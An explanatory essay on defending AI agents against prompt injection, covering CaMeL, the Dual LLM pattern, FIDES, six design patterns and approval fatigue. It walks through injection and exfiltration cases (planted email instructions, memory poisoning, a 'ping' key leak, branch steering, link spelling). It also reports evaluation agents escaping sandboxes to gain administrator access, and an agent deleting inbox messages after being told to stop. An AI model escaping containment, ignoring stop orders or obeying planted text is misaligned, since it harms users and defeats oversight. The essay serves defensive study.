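Suppose that, for a translation service, deleting a harmless sentence does nine times as much damage as letting a malicious one through. The service should delete a sentence only if the chance that it is malicious is above 90 per cent. For an agent that makes payments, letting a malicious sentence through might do 99 times as much damage as deleting a harmless one, so the agent should delete any sentence with more than a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. A model can't work out these ratios from the sentence,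 and a developer who sells the same protected model to both customers can't choose one threshold that suits them both.

Ideally a model would keep planted text without obeying it, and further training can bring it closer to that. The researchers retrained the smaller SecAlign model to favour processing planted text over leaving it out, and leaving it out over obeying it. They then tested it on editing tasks, which they had excluded from the training. The retrained model processed the planted text correctly in 80.6 per cent of cases, up from 43.2 per cent, and obeyed it in 0.7 per cent, down from 1.1 per cent. Much of the lost content therefore resulted from what SecAlign's original training had rewarded. The planted texts were fixed, however, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained model might get it to obey more often.

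## Can control be kept outside the language model?

A language model generates tool calls, but ordinary software runs them. A developer can therefore accept that a stranger's text will sometimes mislead the model, and write the software to block the resulting calls.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for building every agent this way. An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted, so it checks every program's permissions before letting it open a file. The researchers, from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several American universities, want developers to treat a language model the same way. Ordinary software called a reference monitor would check each action against a written policy before allowing it. Text that the model reads couldn't change the policy, and the monitor would also block forbidden actions caused by the model's own mistakes.

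In the inbox example, a check on permissions alone would let the assistant send the invoice, because it has permission to send mail. The software must also determine whether the user or the stranger prompted this email.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools, so it can do little damage if an email misleads it. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

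Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the result as $VAR2. When the privileged model requests that $VAR2 be displayed, the controller shows the user the summary. In this exchange, the privileged model handles only the variable names. It can receive an answer drawn from the email only if the controller can check that answer, for instance by confirming that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

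Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let a stranger's text reach the privileged model.

The design also had a flaw that he hadn't noticed. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison reproduces their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address. The assistant then follows the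 plan unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

### The inbox example in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged model write its whole plan in advance, as a short program. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which language models already write well. For the inbox example, where the user wants a summary of the day's emails and any meetings added to the calendar, it might look like this:

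```
emails   = get_emails(today)
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
meetings = ask_quarantined("List the meetings and times", emails)
for m in meetings:
    add_to_calendar(m.title, m.time)
show_user(summary)
```

The planner writes this program after seeing only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. An interpreter, which carries out code step by step, then runs it. The first line fetches the emails, including the stranger's request to forward an invoice. The second gives them to the quarantined model, which may well be fooled and might even write a valid call to the send tool. But the interpreter stores the model's output as the value of `summary` and never treats that value as code. Nothing in the program sends an email, so at worst the stranger's request can appear in the summary or put a false entry in the calendar.

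This resembles a parameterised query, except that a language model writes a new structure for each request, so nobody has to foresee what users will ask.

CaMeL's interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record a value's sources and who may read it. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were references that carried permission to use a file. In the example with Bob, the address comes from the meeting notes, so it inherits their tags.

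Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for the send tool might allow an email if the user knows the recipient, and otherwise require the user's approval. An attacker's address from the notes would fail this check even though the plan includes sending an email.

A language model mixes the user's purposes with a stranger's in a single calculation. CaMeL puts each tool call on its own line of code, as in Hardy's compiler, so the interpreter can check where every argument came from.

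Willison also points out a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the user's own computer could process the emails, while a larger commercial model would receive only the request.

### What does CaMeL guarantee?

An ordinary agent chooses its actions from the user's request u and the content c together. CaMeL splits this into two steps, where t stands for the descriptions of the tools:

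```
plan    = planner(u, t)
actions = run(plan, c)
```

The content has no part in the first step, so it can't add a tool call to the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. The content can still supply values and determine which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the user is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry can cause a refusal, but it can't cause a bank transfer. Policies add a separate guarantee about the values, which is only as good as the policies' rules.

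Both guarantees require that the request come entirely from the user. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, the planner reads it as part of the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt among the gaps that businesses would need to close. Outside text can also end up in data that the system treats as the user's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a web page or document write instructions into the assistant's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the addresses of invisible images.

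The interpreter must also track every value correctly, which is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands built a mathematical model of CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In their example, the planner itself writes an email's subject and body, so planted text can't change them, and the address extracted from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label. But they also found, as Peters-Gill and colleagues report, that CaMeL's real interpreter can miss a dependency in code like this:

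```
urgent = False
if "urgent" in email:
    urgent = True
```

If the word isn't in the email, the last line never runs, and `urgent` can keep its original trusted label even though its value depends on what the sender wrote. A policy that relied on the label could then allow something it should have blocked. Programmers can fix this fault in the software without making any language model harder to fool.

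### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals, set in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for systems where one agent delegates to several others, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They turned off CaMeL's policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and the original CaMeL.

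| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two of the models, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may simply be too weak, since stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test. For the newest models, the case for CaMeL therefore rests much more on how it works than on these scores. Its fixed plan rules out added tool calls however clever the planted text is, whereas GPT-5.5's results cover only the texts the researchers tried.

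This protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a harsher result for CaMeL on the single-agent AgentDojo benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. The researchers may not have got the best out of CaMeL, since they were comparing it with their own system. They also had to adapt its published code to their test, and CaMeL's results are sensitive to such details. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results from it only after describing the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code to handle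 the output before seeing any.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or add a warning to the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its planner has to write a whole program, while an ordinary agent only names its next tool.

### When one agent gives orders to another

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, all the attacks that got past CaMeL did so as one agent passed work to another. The researchers demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took the user's request, a database agent looked things up, and a notification agent could send Slack messages and emails. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all the job applicants. Someone had planted a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

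The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. The coordinator then told the notification agent to send Julie "this summary" and pasted the summary into the message. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted text, as its user's request. Its planner therefore wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the details to the attacker.

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, splits every message between agents into two parts. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, and any tool output travels separately as a named variable that the planner can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the tests succeeded against Multi-CaMeL, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only 3.2 percentage points lower than when CaMeL was applied to each agent.

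### Six patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL is a general-purpose system, but many products do only one job and can use something simpler. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that an agent built to do any task can meet this requirement with current models, so each design limits what the agent can do.

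| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of actions | Alter the text of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools or affect how others read theirs | Get that document misclassified |
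| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Corrupt the details that the other model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The model doesn't see the user's prompt when it writes the reply | Influence the step before the prompt is removed |

The action selector suits a customer service bot that can only offer a link to the last order or open the payment settings. A customer's question determines which action the bot chooses, but the action's result never reaches the model.

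Map-reduce works well for large collections of files. Suppose a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes the email. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

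The last pattern defends against a malicious user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request from its context before writing the reply, so the added text can't affect the price it quotes.

CaMeL belongs to the fifth pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the second, fourth and fifth patterns for an email and calendar assistant like the one in the inbox example. All three keep a stranger from choosing which tools the assistant uses, but they leave the user's mailbox open to false information.

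### Dropping privileges to match the text

The rule that David C favours, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, doesn't require a plan in advance. If P(w) is the set of actions that a writer w may take, a model whose context contains text by several writers may take only the actions open to all of them:

```
allowed = P(w₁) ∩ P(w₂) ∩ … ∩ P(wₙ)
```

The stranger in the inbox example has no privileges, so once that one email is in the context, the assistant can no longer use its tools. It can finish the summary but can't add the budget meeting to the calendar.

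David C justifies this strictness by saying that a developer should assume a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker the tools directly. A developer who wouldn't let a stranger use the send tool shouldn't give it to a model that is reading the stranger's email.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar rule but lets the agent avoid reading data unnecessarily. It labels each piece of data by how far the system can trust it and who may see it. When text enters the planner's context, the context takes on that text's restrictions. If reading a tool's result would restrict what the agent can do next, FIDES hides the result in a variable, as Willison's controller does. The planner can still query a quarantined model about the result, but the answer must be in a fixed format,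 such as yes or no.

FIDES calls its planner again after each step, so the plan can change. It therefore relies heavily on its policies. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo with the policies in place, but practical attacks succeeded without them, as they did with every other planner that Costa and colleagues tried. Under the policies, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

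When a model combines several labeled texts, nobody can yet tell which ones influenced a given word of its output. The software has to assume that all of them did, so a summary of 40 emails carries the restrictions of all 40 senders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. After enough steps, every value may carry every label, and the labels no longer help distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

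### Attacks that need no injected instruction

A stranger who can't get the assistant to take a new action can still give it false information. If the stranger writes in an email that the budget meeting is cancelled, CaMeL would show the user a summary that repeats the claim. No policy would block the summary, because the user asked for it. A person reading the email might believe the claim too if the email came from an account that looked like the colleague's.

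False information does more harm when it becomes an argument in a permitted action. The message about a new address for invoices contains no instruction, and if the user has asked the assistant to pay the month's bills, the plan already includes a payment. CaMeL tags the account details as coming from an email and can require approval. But if the policy accepts details from any known supplier, an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox will pass the check, because the interpreter can check where the details came from but not whether they are true.

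Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found a version of this problem that policies can hardly address. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), they adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for everything that might appear. For example, many websites open with a cookie notice, so the plan includes a step to find and close it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The model that reads the screen then returns the fake notice's position, the agent clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

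Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering because the attacker picks a path that the plan already contains. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a policy for clicks can check only a position on the screen, where the button may be harmless or dangerous. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to confirm the first one's reading of the screen. They also built an attack to get around each check, one by writing the false notice into the page's code and the other by making tiny changes to an image. Because the checks depend on models and on how the screen looks, they can make an attack less likely but don't restore a guarantee of security.

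An attacker can also use the summary itself against the user. Willison warned in 2023 that a quarantined model might produce text that persuades the user to copy a coded string containing private data into a website. Links and images in the answer need controls too, as EchoLeak showed.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

When the user tells the assistant to do what Priya asks in her email, a planner can't determine which tools it will need without reading the email. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contains. They call all other tasks data-dependent, and give the example of a request to complete everything due today in a to-do list.

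CaMeL can handle some of these tasks by planning for several possibilities. The program for Priya's email could include one branch for sending a file and another for moving a meeting. An attacker who had taken over Priya's account could then trigger only those two actions. But if Priya asked for something the planner hadn't anticipated, the assistant couldn't do it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of CaMeL's task failures. An ordinary agent could call another tool after seeing a result, while CaMeL had to continue with its program. Sometimes a helper agent couldn't find data for the right dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the program used without detecting the mismatch.

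A plan that covers every possibility must be much longer when the model operates a computer through its screen. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. Even with these long plans, the leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent, apparently because a detailed plan helped them.

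Another approach fixes the agent's permissions in advance, but not its plan. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets a coding agent's permissions from a trusted policy before the agent reads any untrusted files, then checks every action against them. The programmer in the earlier example could let the agent follow whatever instructions it found in a project's instruction file, as long as the agent stayed inside the project's folder and used approved commands. A malicious file could still make the agent write bad code in that folder, which CaMeL's fixed plan might have prevented. SecureClaw also lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, which probably helps explain why it completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

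### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues admit that CaMeL needs people to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself. He adds that if the policies require approval too often, users will start approving everything.

The developer of a phone app can choose its permissions once because the app always does the same job, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. A good policy would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read other pages. Somebody or something has to change the policy when the agent's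 context already contains text by strangers.

A language model could write a new policy for each request, but it might misunderstand the request or leave out a case. Rules such as "don't share sensitive data" are especially hard to turn into code, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for methods to show that a policy matches what its author meant, but accepts that no such method can be certain while people state their wishes in ordinary language.

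Rules also need to refer to actions with a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the requests the browser sends to websites rather than individual clicks. It is much easier to write a rule about a request to post a comment or transfer money than about a click at a certain point on the screen. This approach is harder to apply to desktop programs, which may not send such requests.

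CaMeLoT, a successor to CaMeL from September 2026, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company whose security staff must approve any decision to cut a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT turns the plan's code into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. It can also enforce rules about a whole job, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, and somebody still has to decide what the rules should be.

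### When the surrounding software fails

Commercial products already use some of these ideas. Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model's judgement of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can reach.

An earlier attack on Claude Code shows how a small mistake in the rules can undo them. The program asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed `ping`, presumably because the rule's author thought it was harmless. `ping` checks whether another computer is reachable, and first has to look up that computer's name. Text planted in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them into the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

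More capable models may find such gaps without an attacker's help. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' own safeguards for the test and was relying on sandboxes to contain them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages. They got that service to make requests for them and used it to pass messages between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

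The package service was a confused deputy because it had wider access than the agents and did not check what they used it for. The researchers conclude, fairly given how the agents got out, that the containment was incomplete and that complete containment could have worked. But useful agents usually need shared services like this, and the people who build the agents' limits have to find every indirect route through those services before the agents do.

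## When is chat the wrong way to give commands?

A developer who has put limits on a language model still has to decide how people will give it commands. They could type into a chat box or press a button, such as "Archive" in a mail program. The button needs no interpretation because it can mean only one thing.

### Dijkstra's case for formal commands

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against giving computers orders in ordinary language. People had long complained that computers carried out obviously mistaken instructions, and some wanted machines they could instruct in their native languages. Dijkstra replied that the effort of writing in a formal language isn't wasted, because a formal text has to satisfy a few simple rules, so a machine can reject a good deal of nonsense before it does anything. He thought the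 "naturalness" of ordinary language amounted to how easily people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

He also doubted that people would have less work if the machine did more. People and machines have to communicate across an interface, and changing it can make more work for both. He therefore favoured narrow interfaces, which accept only a limited range of well-defined messages.

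People who can't program now get working software by asking for it, so Dijkstra was wrong to expect natural language programming to fail. His point about errors has held up better. A misspelt `mv` produces an error message, but an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" may delete the files. Formal commands don't prevent every mistake, as Dijkstra accepted, since a computer will still delete the wrong folder if someone types that folder's name.

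### Acting on things or talking about them

By the 1980s people could also control computers by pointing at things on a screen and moving them, which designers called direct manipulation. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Hutchins, Hollan and Norman contrasted it with conversation. In a conversation, the user describes an action and the system describes the result, so the interface stands between the user and a world the user can't see. With direct manipulation, the user drags a picture of a file into a folder and sees it arrive.

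They described two gaps that any interface has to bridge. The "gulf of execution" is between what a person wants and what the system accepts, and the "gulf of evaluation" is between what the system shows and what the person needs to know about the result. Chat makes the first gap very small, because users can type what they want, but it can make the second larger. If an assistant reports that it has tidied the mailbox, the user has to open the mailbox to see what it did.

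Chat can handle requests that no designer foresaw. Nobody makes a button for "find the suppliers who raised their prices since spring and draft a polite complaint to each", and doing it by hand would take an afternoon. This flexibility is a bigger advantage than having no syntax to learn, which chat's supporters often mention but which Hutchins and colleagues also claimed for direct manipulation. They also acknowledged the power of the abstractions that language provides. Gentner and Nielsen (1996), in *The Anti-Mac Interface*, went further and explored an interface based on language, with control shared between the person and the computer.

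Desain's *Direct manipulation and the design of user interfaces* (1988) found the two approaches complementary in many respects. A mail program can use chat to find messages and draft replies, and keep a button for sending the replies.

### Ambiguous orders and other people's orders

Chat combines two problems that need different solutions. The user's own order may be ambiguous, and somebody else's text may pass for an order.

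*Abstractions for AI-Based User Interfaces and Systems* (Renda, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) addressed the first problem before today's chatbots existed. In its example, a user asks for a lunch meeting at noon but doesn't say which day. The paper's programming language lets the software try the meeting on each weekday in a "hypothetical world", a temporary copy of the calendar, and check for conflicts before committing one version to the real calendar. An assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" could similarly show the user which files would disappear before deleting any.

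That problem doesn't involve an attacker, and a clearer order doesn't prevent prompt injection. Suppose the developer in the inbox example replaces the chat box with a button marked "Summarise today's emails". The order is now unambiguous, but the model still reads the stranger's email, and if it has the send tool it may still forward the invoice. The risk of prompt injection depends on what the model reads and what it can do afterwards.

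### When the words leave out what matters

A clear command from the right person can still lack the information needed to judge whether it is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) examines this problem in chat interfaces to industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines. Suppose an operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone who reaches in. The command is acceptable if the beams are clear and dangerous if something is blocking them, but its text doesn't show which is the case.

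When the same command is safe in one case and dangerous in another, a model that sees only the command can't tell the two apart, just as an assistant can't tell a real refund approval from a fake one if it has no way to check. It has to treat both cases alike, so on average it gets one of the two right, however capable it is. The researchers tested four open models on 15 such pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the model allowed the safe case and refused the dangerous one.

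| Model | Command only | With the safety rules | With the rules and the machine's state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the machine's state, the model received identical text for both halves of each pair, so its few successes were random variation. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem, because Mistral Small, given only the command, refused all 50 cases in the full set and still scored 66 per cent, as 33 of them were dangerous.

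The test is small, its developers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no command reached a real machine. Larger models might do better when they have the machine's state, but no model can make up for that information when it's missing. A button marked "100 RPM" contains no information about the light curtain either, but it can still be safe if the controller checks the light curtain before changing the speed.

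Taukoor and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to make the final decision. A model may translate the operator's words into a proposed change, but the software then reads the machine's state from a trusted source and applies the rules. They also want the controller to keep its own safety checks. They cite an existing spray-coating machine whose chat interface has no safety check between the model and the controller, although the interface's designers say one could be added.

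### Forms, buttons and typed commands

Older interfaces can carry commands separately from the text the model reads. Each limits the user in a different way and still leaves outsiders some way to interfere.

| Interface | What the software receives | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Button | One fixed action on one item | The user picks the wrong item, or another program fakes the click |
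| Form | Separate values, such as a payee and an amount | The user copies a false account number into it |
| Typed command | A line in a fixed grammar | The user pastes in a command without understanding it |
| Confirmation screen | Yes or no to one proposed action | The description is misleading, or the user doesn't read it |

Buttons and forms suit frequent actions with details known in advance, such as payments. Typed commands cover more actions, but people have to learn them. A confirmation screen is the easiest to combine with chat, because the user can ask for anything and needs to approve only the important steps.

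When an action needs confirmation, the software around the model has to enforce it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Both of her orders were text in the model's context, and nothing forced the model to follow them. If the mail software had held each deletion until she pressed a button, the model could not have deleted anything without her approval.

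### Who writes the question?

A confirmation also fails if the model writes its text. A model that has followed the stranger's request might write, "Shall I send the meeting summary to your colleague?" while the pending tool call would send the invoice to the stranger. The software should build the question from the tool call, showing the real recipient and attachment.

Seeing the exact command an agent wants to run can still leave a user unable to judge whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything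 automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Approval by habit

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

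The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But habit would produce the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, and the testers' lack of a personal stake doesn't easily explain it, because that didn't change during the session.

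Yan's study covered everyday tasks and people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the actions a model had flagged, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

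| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of the unrequested actions approved when prompted | Share of all unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Saw what a model flagged | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least, mainly because 81 per cent of their rules were "ask" and they usually said yes when asked. A rule of "ask" protects people only if they are willing to say no. However, Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and some approvals may have been sensible, since at least 84 per cent of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

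Asking users for approval less often, and about larger decisions, may work better. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan shows the user what the agent is trying to do, and the user can reject it before the agent does work that would be wasted. But approval at the start can't cover what the agent discovers later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations partway through a task to a single one at the end.

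Automated checks avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they can also miss things. Willison accepts that Anthropic's check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with the check on. This is weak evidence that the check works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without it. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, also imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a particular program to download files before running the tests. The program steals data, but the step would look like ordinary setup work to a person or a model. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

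### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simple rule helps developers decide what an agent may do without anyone's approval. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

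Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on that idea. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check.

The assistant in the inbox example breaks both rules because it reads strangers' emails, can access the whole mailbox and can send mail. Meta discusses a similar email bot and offers three fixes. The bot could read only trusted senders' emails, which would leave the stranger's email out of the summary. It could work without any private data, which would make it useless for a real mailbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which would preserve most of its value.

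If the developer removes the send tool but lets the assistant keep writing to the calendar, the assistant meets Willison's rule, provided that calendar entries, links and images can't carry data out. It still breaks Meta's rule, because it can change the calendar. Meta's stricter rule makes sense here, since the stranger could still get the assistant to delete Thursday's meeting. But asking the user to approve every calendar change adds to the prompts that people approve by habit.

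A private chatbot that reads only its user's words satisfies both rules, even if it can see the user's files and send mail. No stranger's text reaches it unless the user pastes some in. It can still misunderstand its user and delete the wrong files, because neither rule covers ambiguous commands.

A company's public chatbot is different because the company can't trust everyone who types into it. If the bot can look up any customer's account and issue refunds, it has all three of Meta's properties. If it can also show one customer another's details, it has Willison's three as well. Without such access, the bot satisfies both rules but may still embarrass the company. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear, which Willison would call jailbreaking.

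Willison objected to the Rule of Two on similar grounds in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", but an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. The 2022 Twitter bot that threatened to overthrow the president had that combination. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection and warns that satisfying it isn't enough.

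Removing a capability completely can also be hard. Claude's chat app could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so an attacker couldn't tell it to put private data into a new address. But Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following those links. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had opened.

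### Fence it, tolerate it or leave it out

One response is to keep chat but restrict the actions it can trigger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, so companies must keep its tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for ChatGPT by limiting outgoing web requests, which makes stolen data harder to send out but doesn't prevent prompt injection. Restricting actions, as CaMeL also does, preserves the main advantage of chat as long as the permitted actions are broad enough for the requests people make. It also removes some useful features, and OpenAI doesn't recommend Lockdown Mode for everyone.

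Another option is to accept some risk and manage it. *The Economist*, in an article that Willison discusses, compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who couldn't rely on the quality of their iron and so built in extra strength. Willison rejects the comparison for security because an attacker, unlike faulty iron, will look for the 1 per cent of attacks that get through.

His objection is decisive when a single successful attack would be disastrous, but less so when the surrounding software limits the damage. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 2 per cent of them succeed. If the worst result is a misfiled newsletter that takes a dollar's worth of time to restore, the yearly cost is about $20, and it would be only $1,000 if every attack succeeded. If each success could expose a customer database worth a million dollars, the expected loss at the 2 per cent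 rate is $20 million.

The remaining choice is to avoid language models where nobody can tolerate the risk, as David C recommends. This is easiest to justify where the commands are few and known in advance, because chat then adds little. A factory operator who needs six machine speeds can have six buttons, with the light curtain's rule enforced whichever one is pressed. The factory can still use a language model to explain an alarm or search the manual, provided the model has no connection that lets it change the machine's settings.
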